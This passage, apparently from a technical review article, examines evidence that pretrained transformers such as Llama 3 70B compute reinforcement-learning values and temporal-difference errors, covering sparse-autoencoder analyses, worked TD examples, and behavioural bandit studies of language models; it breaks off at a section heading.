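# Temporal-difference signals and value representations in pretrained transformers

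## Values, temporal-difference errors and learning without changing weights

Temporal-difference (TD) learning is a family of methods for teaching a program to predict future reward. The program improves each prediction by comparing it with the prediction it makes one step later, so it can learn before the final outcome arrives. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed the approach in the 1980s, drawing on experiments on animal learning. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes how programmers then used it to build strong backgammon and chess programs, and how neuroscientists used it to explain what certain brain cells signal.

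A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current large language models. Developers train these models mainly to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, a task that contains no rewards in this sense. In 2024 two research groups connected transformers with TD learning. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) found activity resembling TD quantities inside Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*). Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024) proved that a simplified transformer can carry out TD updates while it processes a prompt (*Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*). The two networks are very different, and the results support different conclusions.

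### States, rewards and values

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the learner is in some *state*, takes an *action*, receives a numerical *reward*, and moves to a new state. A *policy* gives the probability of taking each action in each state. Researchers usually assume that the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action. A task that fits this assumption is called a *Markov decision process*.

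Demircan and colleagues used a game that fits in a few lines of text. The player picks left or right and sees either an apple or an orange. The player then picks left or right again and collects some points, and the episode ends. In one line of their sample prompt, the player goes left, sees an apple, goes right and gets 9 points. The first choice earns no points itself, so its value depends entirely on the state it leads to.

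*Value* puts a number on that worth. The value of a state s under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards from s onward, with later rewards counting for less:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …], starting in s and following the policy

The *discount* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, nine points that arrive one step after the next reward count as 8.91. The *action value* Q(s,a) is the same expectation after taking action a in state s. In the fruit game, Q(start, left) is the expected discounted total of all points that follow from going left at the start.

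A learner starts without these numbers and has to estimate them from experience. Suppose it moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r. It now has better information about s than it had a moment ago, because one reward has actually come in and the estimate for s′ covers the rest. The *TD error* is the gap between this newer estimate and the old one:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

A positive δ means that things turned out better than the old estimate implied, and a negative δ that they turned out worse. For action values, Demircan and colleagues used a version named Q-learning, which takes the worth of the next state to be the value of the best action there:

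δ = r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + αδ

The second line is the whole learning rule. The *learning rate* α, a small positive number, sets how far the estimate moves towards the newer one. Estimating how good states are under a fixed policy is called *policy evaluation*, while choosing good actions is called *control*.

### One correction worked through

Demircan and colleagues set γ to 0.99 and α to 0.1 in their model of the fruit game. Suppose a learner with those settings assigns a value of 5 to going right at the apple, its best option there, and a value of 3 to going left at the start. It goes left, sees the apple, goes right and gets 9 points. The episode is over, so there is no next state to count, and δ = 9 − 5 = 4. The learner raises its estimate for going right at the apple by a tenth of that, to 5.4.

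The learner now updates its estimate for the first choice, going left. That choice earned 0 points but led to the apple, where the best action has a value of 5.4. So δ = 0 + 0.99 × 5.4 − 3 = 2.346, and the estimate rises from 3 to about 3.23, even though going left has never earned a point directly.

The order of the two corrections matters a little. If a learner corrects the first choice on arriving at the apple, before the nine points come in, it still uses the old value of 5. Its error is then 0.99 × 5 − 3 = 1.95, and the nine points affect the estimate for the first choice only on a later pass. With either order, repeated episodes bring the estimates closer to the true values. If going right at the apple always earns 9 points, the estimate for going right climbs from 5.4 to 5.76 on the next visit and keeps approaching 9, while the estimate for going left approaches 8.91. The errors shrink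 towards zero, so a fully learned task produces no TD errors unless something in it is random or changes.

### Other ways to arrive at a choice

A program can do well in the fruit game without TD learning, so anyone who claims that a transformer uses TD learning has to rule out the alternatives.

One alternative, the Monte Carlo method, is to wait for the full return (the total discounted reward that actually followed) and correct every estimate at the end. The chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* in Sutton and Barto's textbook compares it with TD using the example of a drive home. A driver leaving the highway expects another 15 minutes on the road, but gets stuck behind a truck and takes 23. The Monte Carlo error for that estimate is 8 minutes, which the driver can compute only after getting home. TD can correct the estimate during the trip. Ten minutes after the highway exit, behind the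 truck, the driver expects 10 more minutes, for a total of 20 instead of 15, so the TD error is 5 minutes. The remaining 3 minutes are the error of the estimate made behind the truck. If the estimates stay fixed during the trip, the TD errors add up exactly to the Monte Carlo error (with discounting, the later ones count for less).

The two methods therefore differ mostly in when they compute errors, and an experimenter can look for this difference. Reaching the apple gives no points, but if the apple is worth more than the learner expected, a TD error occurs on arrival. A Monte Carlo learner can't compute an error until it receives the points.

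A *myopic* learner is simpler still, because it sets γ to 0 and tracks only immediate reward. It can learn that going right at the apple gives a reward of 9. But going left at the start gives no immediate reward, so the estimate for that choice falls towards 0 however good the apple is. Demircan and colleagues note that psychologists know this rule as the Rescorla-Wagner model, a 1972 account of conditioning.

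Planning is the hardest alternative to exclude. A learner can count how often each state follows each action, remember the reward for each action, and calculate values from these records when it needs them. In the fruit game, one visit is enough. Left leads to the apple, and choosing right there earns 9 points, so left is worth 8.91. The table below gives the value of the first choice under each method after the same nine-point episode, starting from an estimate of 3.

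| Method | What it aims at | New value of going left |
|---|---|---|
| TD, after the second choice has moved to 5.4 | 0.99 × 5.4 = 5.35 | 3.23 |
| Full return | 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 | 3.59 |
| Immediate reward only | 0 | 2.70 |
| Planning from a table | 0.99 × 9 = 8.91 | 8.91 |

With enough experience of an unchanging game, every method except the myopic one converges to the same values. A signal inside a network that tracks long-run value is therefore good evidence against the myopic account but weak evidence about the others. To tell TD from planning, an experimenter needs to look at the errors or at how the estimates change during learning.

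### Learning in the weights and learning in the prompt

Reinforcement learning usually works by changing a network's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Wang and colleagues give the example of DQN, a program that adjusted its weights as it played Atari video games. During *in-context reinforcement learning*, the weights stay fixed. The network receives the history of states, actions and rewards as part of its input, and its choices improve as the history gets longer. Wang and colleagues argue that when this happens on tasks that were not in the training data, the improvement is unlikely to come from stored policies and suggests some learning process within the *forward pass*, the single run of computation from input to output.

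An ordinary TD program keeps a table of values in memory and overwrites its entries. A transformer with fixed weights has no such table, so any estimate of the apple's worth has to come from the text of the earlier episodes. If the network forms one, researchers have to look for it in the *activations*, the temporary numbers that the network computes while it processes that text.

"TD learning" can refer to training a network's weights with TD errors or to TD updates that a network computes while its weights stay fixed, and sometimes to both in one experiment. Wang and colleagues used TD errors to train a small transformer, then froze its weights and examined whether it carried out TD updates on the data in its prompt. The α in those updates is unrelated to the step size used in training. By contrast, Demircan and colleagues describe Llama 3 70B as trained only on next-token prediction, with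 no reinforcement learning objective.

Neuroscience made the TD error a natural thing to look for in such a network. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reviewed recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys that learned to touch a lever after a light came on, for a drop of juice. Early in training, most of the neurons fired just after the juice. After several days they fired at the light and no longer at the juice, and if the juice didn't arrive, their firing dropped below its resting rate at the time the juice was due. Between 55 and 80 per cent of the neurons responded in this way. The TD error δ follows the same pattern. It is positive for an unexpected reward or an unexpected cue that predicts one, zero for a fully predicted reward, and negative when a predicted reward is omitted. Dudhabhate and Costa report that later experiments repeated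 the finding across species and recording methods, and that artificially stimulating dopamine neurons in rats can cause learning where none would otherwise occur. They also describe results that the simple theory cannot explain, including a role for dopamine in learning without any reward. By their account, dopamine signals mostly fit a simple TD model in tasks that such a model can solve, and the mismatches occur in other tasks. Similarly, evidence of TD errors in a transformer that has played only small games may not extend to more complex tasks.

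### Tools for examining a transformer

A transformer passes text through a stack of *layers*, blocks of computation with the same design but different weights. In each layer, an attention step brings each position information from other positions in the text, and a second step transforms the result at each position separately. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers.

The *residual stream* is the vector, or list of numbers, at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. In Llama 3 70B, it has 8,192 numbers. Demircan and colleagues first looked there for values and TD errors because it carries information from the prompt and from all earlier layers.

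A single number in that vector seldom corresponds to one recognisable concept, because networks tend to spread each concept over many numbers and mix several concepts in each number. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rebuild each activation vector from a few active units out of many. Training penalises the difference between the original and rebuilt vectors, and also penalises the units' total activity to keep the number of active units small.

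A *latent* is one unit of an SAE, and researchers treat it as a candidate feature of the model. A *TD latent* is one whose activity correlates with the TD error of a learning model that the researchers have fitted or run alongside. Because this is only a correlation, the latent may track something else that varies with the TD error, such as plain surprise or the size of the last reward.

A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to predict a chosen quantity from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information in a form the probe can extract, but the network itself may not use it.

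A *lesion* tests whether the network uses a latent or a single number in the activations. The researcher sets it to zero during a forward pass and observes what changes in the output and in later layers. Almost any damage can make a network worse, so the researcher needs to compare the effect with that of a similar-sized lesion in an unrelated part of the network.

### Two quantities that share the name

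The value of the apple is a fact about a game that the prompt describes, but a second line of research uses the word "value" differently. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) treats writing an answer as the task. The state is the question plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model itself. The only reward comes at the end, and it is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The value of a partial answer is therefore the probability that the model, continuing from there, will finish correctly.

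Researchers can estimate this probability by having the model finish the same partial answer many times. If 7 of 10 continuations of a half-solved algebra problem are correct, the estimate is 0.7. If the next paragraph contains a mistake and only 3 of 10 continuations after it are correct, the TD error for that paragraph is about −0.4, ignoring discounting. Xu and colleagues looked for individual numbers in the model's activations that predict either the probability or the TD error. They called the first kind "value neurons" and the second kind "dopamine neurons", by analogy with the brain.

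The same vocabulary and mathematics describe both the worth of a state in a task and the model's own chance of success, but the two quantities can differ completely. A language model may be almost certain to answer correctly when the correct answer is that the orange is worthless. An internal signal for its chance of success would then be high, while a signal for the worth of the state in the game would be low. Finding one signal is therefore not evidence of the other. The clearest terms are *value* for the worth of states in a task and *chance of success* for the model's likelihood of answering correctly.

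Xu and colleagues trained their value probe by TD learning, so its estimates follow TD rules by construction. This is a reasonable way to build a probe, but it leaves open whether the language model itself computes anything by TD.

### Five claims of increasing strength

The statement that transformers learn values can mean several things, and evidence that settles the weakest version may barely touch the strongest.

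1. **The model behaves like a value learner.** Its choices in a reward task fit a learner that uses TD errors better than they fit a myopic learner, or one that merely repeats earlier actions. This concerns outputs alone, and a planner could satisfy it.

2. **The model carries matching signals.** Some of its activations correlate with the values and TD errors of such a learner, more closely than with the quantities that rival accounts predict.

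3. **The model uses those signals.** Lesioning them changes its choices in the direction that the theory predicts, and lesioning unrelated activations does not. A network could use a value signal, however, that it had computed by planning.

4. **The layers run the algorithm.** Successive layers perform successive TD updates on the experience in the prompt. Wang and colleagues proved this for a transformer with simplified attention and weights of a particular form. A proof that some weights do this does not establish that a large language model has such weights.

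5. **Text prediction by itself teaches values.** Next-token training, with no reward objective, is enough to produce value estimates and the means of updating them. Demircan and colleagues offer the hypothesis that TD learning helps a model predict text because it yields a more general picture of the task, for instance through a *successor representation*, a table of how often each state will lead to every other. Testing this claim takes more than finding the signals in a finished model, because the training history has to be known as well. Several of the models that Xu and colleagues studied had already gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

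## How language models behave in reward tasks given as text

Researchers test whether a language model behaves like a value learner by describing a game in the prompt, letting the model choose, adding the outcome to the prompt and asking it to choose again. Demircan and colleagues used two reward tasks, and Llama 3 70B made its own choices in only one of them.

### Playing the fruit game

The two left-or-right choices in the fruit game made four possible routes, each worth a fixed number of points. In the prompt, the researchers told Llama that it was "an optimal reinforcement learning agent" and should get as many points as possible. Llama played 100 separate runs of 30 episodes each. The choices in the first 7 episodes of each run came from a random policy, which gave Llama some experience to learn from. After that, the researchers sampled each move from the probabilities that Llama assigned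 to the two actions.

Llama 3 70B earned significantly more points than chance and often found the best route. The smaller Llama 3 8B stayed roughly at chance, and the researchers concluded that the ability emerges with scale. Size seems to be only part of the explanation, though, because Qwen-2.5-72B played the game less well than Llama 3 70B despite being slightly larger. Gemma-2-27B also played less well.

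To find out how Llama chose its moves, the researchers compared how well three simple models predicted them. The Q-learning model used the same fixed α and γ as the earlier worked example. It averaged its TD errors over the last four transitions, a number the researchers chose because it fitted both Llama's behaviour and its activations well. It then turned the values into probabilities with a *softmax*, which gives higher-valued actions higher probabilities. The myopic model was the same except that γ was 0. The repetition model predicted each move from how often Llama had made it in that state before.

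The measure of fit was the *negative log-likelihood*, the sum of −ln(p) over all moves, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the move Llama made. Lower totals mean a better fit. The typical probability per move (the geometric mean of p) is exp(−total / number of moves). The 100 runs contain 6,000 moves, of which Llama made 4,600 and the random policy 1,400. Demircan and colleagues do not state whether they scored all the moves or only Llama's, so the table covers both cases. The probabilities in the table were calculated from the published totals and do not appear in the paper.

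| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Probability per move, if 4,600 scored | Probability per move, if 6,000 scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 2,729 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Myopic | 2,864 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Coin flip | 3,188 or 4,159 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Repetition | 5,745 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

Q-learning fits better than the myopic model by 135 points over 100 runs, or 1.35 per run. On a typical move, the probability it gives Llama's actual choice is only 2 to 3 per cent higher (for example, 0.55 instead of 0.54). The lead is unlikely to be due to chance (paired test, t(99) = −3.40, p = 0.001). But that t-value implies that the average lead is only about a third of its standard deviation across runs. If the leads follow a bell curve, the myopic model would still fit better in more than a third of the runs.

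Q-learning's lead over the myopic model is small partly because only the first of the two moves can distinguish them. The second move ends the episode, so there is no later reward to discount, and the two models make the same prediction if they share starting values and softmax settings. The first move never earns points itself, so the myopic model treats left and right as equally good. If the whole lead comes from first moves, Q-learning gives Llama's actual first move a typical probability of 0.52 or 0.53. This is some evidence that Llama's first choice depends on where it leads, but the fitted model predicts that choice barely better than chance. A different learning rate might do better.

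The repetition model did worse than a coin flip. Its strength was apparently fixed, since a model with adjustable strength could have matched the coin with its strength set to zero. Llama may therefore still have a habit of repeating itself, despite the model's poor score. Demircan and colleagues suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model, because pretrained language models tend to repeat.

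### Predicting another learner's moves

In the second task, Llama had to predict each next move of a Q-learning agent from a prompt listing the agent's positions, moves and points. Demircan and colleagues trained 50 of these agents to walk from a fixed start to a fixed goal on a 5×5 grid. Reaching the goal added 1 point and ended the episode, while every other step subtracted 1 point. The agents made fewer and fewer random moves over the first 15 episodes and none after that.

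Llama's predictions improved over the 320 steps that the researchers analysed. But an agent that has finished exploring walks the same route again and again, so Llama could have learned the route without paying attention to the points. To check this, the researchers kept the moves the same and changed only the rewards in the prompt:

- **Random rewards.** Each step earned 1 or −1 at random. Llama predicted the moves less well than with the true rewards.
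- **No rewards.** Removing the points made no difference while the agent was exploring. Later on, Llama did better with the true rewards.
- **Swapped signs.** The goal now cost a point and every other step earned one. Llama again did better with the true rewards, but the difference was smaller than with no rewards.

In the last two comparisons, the true rewards raised the probability of the correct move by at most about 7 percentage points, so most of Llama's success came from the rest of the record.

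Swapping the signs of the rewards did less harm than removing the points, although the swap makes the goal the worst square on the grid and should be the most harmful change for a learner that tries to maximize the rewards as given. This is possibly because the goal is still the one square with a different number, and the prompt separately says to reach the goal in as few steps as possible. Llama could use the points to locate the goal without adding them up into values.

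### Copying as a rival explanation

A reviewer of the paper suggested that Llama might simply copy the best episode so far. Demircan and colleagues turned this idea into a *look-up model*, which favours the action taken in each state during the highest-scoring past episode. A fitted parameter controls how strongly it favours that action. Q-learning predicted Llama's choices in the fruit game better than the look-up model did, but on the 5×5 grid the look-up model's predictions were very similar to Llama's.

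The researchers then used a 7×7 grid and started each episode from a random square. The best past episode often contained nothing about the agent's current square, and the look-up model's performance fell to about chance. Llama still learned to predict the agent's moves, including in episodes that began on squares the agent had previously only passed through. In those episodes, Llama's probabilities matched those of the Q-learning agent.

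Demircan and colleagues conclude that Llama is "indeed doing TD learning", but their result rules out only copying from a single episode. Once an agent has settled on its moves, a program could predict them by copying the move the agent made on its last visit to the same square, whichever episode that was in. The prompt also gives each position as coordinates, so a program that had located the goal could predict a step towards it by comparing the goal's coordinates with the agent's. The paper does not compare Llama with either rule on the grid. Testing Llama on squares the agent had never visited would help to separate the explanations, because neither copying nor a table of learned values could predict a move there, but the coordinate rule still could.

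There is more evidence of copying in newer models. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave language models records of earlier attempts at a task, each with its score, and asked them to try again. The tasks were short programming problems and ScienceWorld, a text game based on school science. In the main experiment, Qwen-3.5-9B did clearly better with the records than without them, but hardly better with true scores than with random scores or none. Even when the researchers reversed the scores, so that the worst attempts appeared best, the model did much better than with no records.

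The researchers also measured how much a record raises the probability that the model will write the same program again. Showing the worst attempt without a score raised its log-probability by 0.416 per token. Adding a score, true or false, changed this increase by at most 0.058, about 14 per cent. As reinforcement learning predicts, good scores made repetition more likely and bad scores made it less likely. The order of the records mattered more. Moving the best attempt to the end of the list raised the share of exact repeats from 3.0 to 13.2 per cent.

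Kwon and colleagues also tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, and found that the models did better with true scores than with either random or reversed ones in only 14 of 360 combinations of model and problem. In 213 combinations, the models did not improve. The remaining 133 count as insensitive to reward, but this group includes ties, so it may contain easy problems that a model solves whatever the scores are.

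These results fit the grid task better than the fruit game. A program contains many clues to its quality, and an agent's past moves contain most of the information Llama needs to predict the next one. In the fruit game, the words "left" and "orange" give no hint of how many points will follow, so a model has little information except the points themselves. Model size may also matter, since the open models in the study have at most 9 billion parameters and Llama 3 8B failed even at the fruit game. Kwon and colleagues say that models above 100 billion parameters remain untested.

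### Planning as a rival explanation

Demircan and colleagues adapted the fruit game from an experiment that psychologists designed to distinguish planning from learning by reward alone. In the original, each first choice leads to its usual second state only 70 per cent of the time, according to *CogBench* (2024), a set of psychology experiments for language models.

The other 30 per cent of trials distinguish a simple TD learner from a planner. Suppose left usually leads to the apple and right to the orange, but this time left leads to the orange, which gives a large reward. A simple TD learner raises its value for left, because left came before the reward. A planner goes right next time, because right is the more reliable way to reach the orange. According to *CogBench*, people show a mixture of the two patterns.

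In the version that Llama played, left always led to the same fruit, so the surprising transitions never occurred, and a good result after going left made left more attractive to both kinds of learner. A planner learns faster, but the seven random episodes at the start hide much of this advantage. They cover all four routes in about half of the runs, so a planner would often know the whole game before Llama made its first choice. From then on, the two learners would mostly prefer the same moves.

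Researchers who study the original task usually include planning among their models. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026), for example, uses a TD learner and a hybrid of TD learning and planning as baselines for the task. Demircan and colleagues fitted no planner to Llama's choices in either reward task. They also ran a version of the fruit game in which the two first choices switched destinations halfway through. A planner could reverse its first choice after seeing the switch once, while a Q-learner with α = 0.1 would need many episodes. But the researchers used these runs to study Llama's activations and did not report which learner best predicted its choices after the switch.

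### Updating in simpler tasks

Most other behavioural studies use *bandits*, tasks in which a player repeatedly chooses between options such as slot machines with unknown payouts. A choice in a bandit has no effect on later states, so the TD error reduces to the reward minus the current estimate, and Q-learning becomes identical to the myopic model. Bandits can show how a language model's choices respond to good and bad results, but not whether it values distant rewards.

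*In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters* (Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, played slot machines in four imaginary casinos. Each play paid either 50 cents or nothing. A learning model with separate learning rates for better-than-expected and worse-than-expected results fitted Claude's choices much better than one with a single rate. The fitted rates were 0.87 for better results and 0.10 for worse ones. At these rates, one win raises a machine's estimated value from 25 cents to about 47 cents, and it then takes six losses in a row to bring the estimate back below 25.

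Claude gave more weight to results that supported its own decisions. For the machine it had chosen, good results counted for more than bad ones. When the prompt also gave the result of the machine it had not chosen, bad results for that machine counted for more than good ones. When the prompt described someone else's choices, good and bad results counted equally. An ordinary TD learner has one learning rate and treats all these cases alike, so Claude's choices fit the general form of error correction but not the textbook rule. Schubert and colleagues found the same three patterns in small networks that they had trained by reinforcement learning to do well in such tasks, so the asymmetry may be a sensible strategy rather than a defect.

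Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, studied what a model learns about each option. In one of their five tasks, a machine that paid about $18 always appeared next to one that paid $15, and a machine that paid about $21 always appeared next to one that paid $24. They then offered the model pairs of machines that had never appeared together. A learner that stores payouts picks the $21 machine over the $18 machine, but one that stores only which machine paid more in its pair picks the $18 machine.

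The four models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B, favoured options with the better record within their pair. They chose these options 72 per cent of the time, whereas a player with perfect knowledge of the payouts would have done so 62.5 per cent of the time in this task. The figure rose to 93 per cent when the prompt stated which machine had paid more in each round. Across all the tasks, this extra wording improved choices in familiar pairs but worsened them in new pairs. The payouts were the same with both prompts, so what the models learned depended partly on the wording.

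These four models had been further trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, so Hayes and colleagues repeated the task with Gemma-7B, which had only been trained to predict text. It chose past winners 91 per cent of the time with the explicit comparisons and 61 per cent without them, slightly below the ideal rate. Training on text prediction alone can evidently produce the bias, though in this model it appeared only when the prompt included the comparisons.

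### Exploring too little

A value learner also has to try options whose value it doesn't know. In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 13B on a bandit task with five buttons. One button gave a reward 60 per cent of the time, and the others 40 per cent. In more than 60 per cent of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 stopped trying the best button early on and never returned to it.

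Only GPT-4 did well, and only when the prompt included a hint to explore, a request to reason step by step, and a summary of each button's average payout. It failed when the raw history replaced the summary. A value learner would have to estimate the averages itself, so GPT-4 succeeded only when another program had done this part of the work. However, failing to explore is not evidence against value learning, because a learner with accurate updates will also get stuck if it always takes the option that looks best. The random episodes at the start of the fruit game made exploration easier for Llama, so its success there is little evidence that it can explore.

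Newer language models still commit to one option early. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), models had 50 rounds to find out which of two partners was better at a job. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it. In many runs, the partner they stayed with was the worse one.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports similar behaviour in GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5 and DeepSeek. When two options, X and Y, each gave a reward 25 per cent of the time, the models nearly always chose X first. At the least random setting, one option made up 80 per cent or more of the choices in at least 90 per cent of each model's runs. When X was rewarded 75 per cent of the time and Y 25 per cent, the models chose X in 95 to 98 per cent of trials. This apparent learning partly reflects a lucky first choice, because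 the models tended to start with X anyway.

The researchers fitted a Rescorla-Wagner model to these choices and found low learning rates, between 0.09 and 0.33. They also estimated how strongly the values determine the choice, capping the estimates at 5, and nearly all of them reached the cap. This cap limits how consistent the fitted learner can be. When two options are equally poor, one that the learner knows well has a value near 0.25 and an untried one has a value of 0. At the cap, the fitted learner would still pick the untried option about 22 per cent of the time. The language models switched after only 3 to 9 per cent of losses at the least random setting, so they were more rigid than the fitted learner could be. A habit of repeating the last choice could produce this pattern without slow updating of values, and Wang, Ward and Zhang propose adding such a habit to the Rescorla-Wagner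 model as a next step.

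## Features that match values and temporal-difference errors

A Q-learning model fits Llama 3 70B's moves in the fruit game slightly better than rival models do, but the moves alone don't show what happens inside the network. Demircan and colleagues therefore searched Llama's activations for numbers that rise and fall with the values and TD errors of a Q-learning model. They found such numbers in both reward tasks, and in two other language models. The numbers are harder to interpret, because simpler quantities, such as the points Llama has just received, often change at the same time as a TD error.

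### How the search worked

The researchers recorded Llama's activations at the word just before each move. They used the token "pick" in the fruit game, where the prompt describes moves in phrases such as "You pick left", and "go" in the grid task, where the phrase is "You go down". At that token, Llama has processed the whole history up to the current state but not the move. Using the same word every time also prevents differences between words from being mistaken for differences in value.

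Any TD error Llama has computed by then must be for a transition that has already happened. After "You see an apple", it is the error for arriving at the apple. At the start of the next episode, it is the error for the points just received.

The researchers also ran two other versions of the fruit game, in which either the rewards or the destinations changed halfway through. They expected these changes to produce large TD errors, which would make a matching signal easier to find. In total they collected 18,000 vectors for each layer, which corresponds to 100 runs of 60 moves for each of the three versions.

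They then trained a separate SAE for each of Llama's 80 layers, and another 80 for the grid task. An SAE converts a vector h from the residual stream into a list of latents z, replacing any negative latent with zero. It then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of those latents, giving an approximate copy ĥ. Training minimises this loss:

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z‖₁²

The first term penalises errors in the copy. The second penalises the square of the latents' total activity, weighted by β = 0.00001. A larger β would leave fewer latents active and make the copy less accurate. The loss includes neither rewards nor TD errors, so training does not push any latent to match δ.

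Each SAE had 16,384 latents, twice the dimension of its input, but the researchers found only a few dozen active latents per layer. Each SAE had about 268 million weights, more than the 147 million numbers in the 18,000 vectors.

Finally, the researchers correlated every latent with the Q-values and TD errors from both the Q-learning model and the myopic model. They plotted the highest correlation for each layer.

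The δ in these comparisons is smoother than the one in the textbook formula because it is an average. In the fruit game, it is the same average the researchers used to predict Llama's moves, taken over four transitions that cover two whole episodes. In the grid task, it is taken over the entire history. Demircan and colleagues justify the averaging by noting that a transformer can easily combine information from many past episodes, and that some reinforcement learning programs also compute their errors over batches of stored experience. But averaging removes much of the step-by-step detail that distinguishes a TD error from other signals.

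### Matches in the two reward tasks

In the fruit game, the latent that best matched the TD error δ was in layer 34 (r = 0.58), and the two share about a third of their variance (r² = 0.34). Other latents tracked the Q-values and the myopic values, and both kinds of match developed gradually across layers.

The grid task produced closer matches. The researchers chose four latents to lesion later, each from a different layer at or after layer 40. Each latent had a correlation of at least 0.75 with δ, so it shared at least 56 per cent of its variance with δ.

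The grid task also included better comparisons. Llama was given an agent's moves, and in most layers the latents matched that agent's Q-values more closely than they matched the myopic values or the values of an agent trained on random rewards. The values of the look-up model, which copies the best past episode, also fitted less well, especially on the 7×7 grid. For TD errors, the agent Llama observed again gave the best match in most layers, but the myopic errors also correlated highly.

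None of these comparisons rules out the possibility that the latents encode distance to the goal rather than value. Because an agent loses a point for every step before the goal, one that has learned the route values a good move right next to the goal at 1 point and a good move four steps away at about −2. A network that has located the goal could compute the distance from the coordinates in the prompt, without learning any values. A latent that encodes distance would therefore match the Q-values well once the agent had finished learning.

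Demircan and colleagues also plotted the layer-34 latent alongside δ for six runs of each version of the fruit game. The two curves made similar jumps when the rewards or the destinations changed. The researchers call this comparison qualitative, and they rescaled both curves to run from 0 to 1. A similar plot compares a latent with the value of going left. Both dip at some points late in the run, as the researchers expect when Llama reaches a state where left is the worse choice.

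An SAE latent can't be negative, but it can still represent both positive and negative TD errors if it has a positive resting level and drops below it when outcomes are worse than expected, as dopamine neurons do. Alternatively, separate latents could represent positive and negative errors. If δ followed a bell curve around zero, a latent that matched every positive error and was otherwise zero would have a correlation of 0.86 with δ. Splitting the signs between two latents would therefore explain only part of the gap between 0.58 and 1.

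The researchers later repeated most of their analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. In the grid task, the results closely matched those for Llama. Gemma and Qwen play the fruit game less well than Llama, and the learning models predicted their moves less accurately, but the correlations inside Gemma and Qwen were similar to Llama's.

This makes it unlikely that the matches are specific to Llama, but it also means that a model can have them without playing well. The weaker models may compute TD errors but use them poorly. Or the matching latents may track something that any good text predictor would extract from the prompt, such as how many points came up recently.

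### Reward, surprise and position in the run

A simple example shows when a TD error differs from the alternatives. A learner uses the paper's settings (γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1) and starts with estimates of 0. In every episode it goes left, sees the apple, goes right and gets 9 points. It updates its first estimate when it reaches the apple and its second when it receives the points. The errors in the table are calculated from the update rule, not taken from the paper.

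| Episode | Points | Error for the first choice | Error for the second choice | Average of the last four errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.00 | 9.00 | n/a |
| 2 | 9 | 0.89 | 8.10 | 4.50 |
| 5 | 9 | 2.60 | 5.90 | 4.31 |
| 10 | 9 | 3.45 | 3.49 | 3.56 |
| 20 | 9 | 2.54 | 1.22 | 1.95 |
| 30 | 9 | 1.35 | 0.42 | 0.92 |

At first, the TD error is nearly the same as the reward, with a correlation of 0.95 over the first five episodes, so a latent that only tracked points would look like a TD latent. By the end, the learner predicts the nine points, and most of the remaining error comes from the first choice, which earns nothing. The correlation over the last five episodes is −0.97. Late episodes of an unchanging game are therefore useful for distinguishing TD latents from latents that track reward.

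Averaging over four transitions removes this contrast, because every average covers two first choices and two second choices. The averages decline steadily, and their correlation with the episode number is stronger than −0.99. A latent whose activation simply fell as the prompt got longer would match them almost perfectly. Averaging also makes the myopic model harder to rule out. In this example, the correlation between the full TD error and the myopic one is 0.80 before averaging and 0.94 after.

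Llama's actual runs were less regular, because the first seven episodes were random and different routes earned different points. The runs in which the game changed halfway through are even more informative. Suppose the game changes after 15 of the episodes above. By then, the learner assigns a value of 7.15 to going right at the apple and 4.02 to going left at the start. Suppose it also assigns 0 to the orange and to going right at the start, which led to the orange before the change.

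| Next event | Reward | Surprising? | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left leads to the apple, as before | 0 | No | +3.06 |
| Right at the apple earns 9 points, as before | 9 | No | +1.85 |
| Right at the apple now earns nothing | 0 | Yes | −7.15 |
| Left now leads to the orange | 0 | Yes | −4.02 |
| Right now leads to the apple | 0 | Yes | +7.08 |

A signal that only tracks position in the run would not jump at any of these events, so the jumps in the layer-34 latent are evidence that position is not the whole explanation. Raw reward is harder to exclude. It is 0 at both changed destinations, where the TD error is large, but the averaged δ also includes the points at the end of each episode, which usually change after a switch too.

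Surprise is the most serious alternative to the TD error, because it is high at all three changes. The last two rows would distinguish them. Both events are equally unexpected, but one is worse than expected and the other better, so a TD latent should move in opposite directions. Demircan and colleagues compared TD errors with surprise only in a different task, which had no rewards. For the fruit game, they do not report correlations with surprise, raw points or position.

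A *partial correlation* would help here. It measures how closely two quantities agree after removing what each shares with a third. Suppose the latent has a correlation of −0.6 with position in the run, and δ has one of −0.8 (both figures are invented). Position alone would then produce a correlation of 0.48 between the latent and δ. If the observed correlation is 0.58, the partial correlation is only (0.58 − 0.48)/√((1 − 0.36)(1 − 0.64)), or about 0.21. A shared trend could therefore account for much of a correlation of this size.

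### Picking the best of many latents

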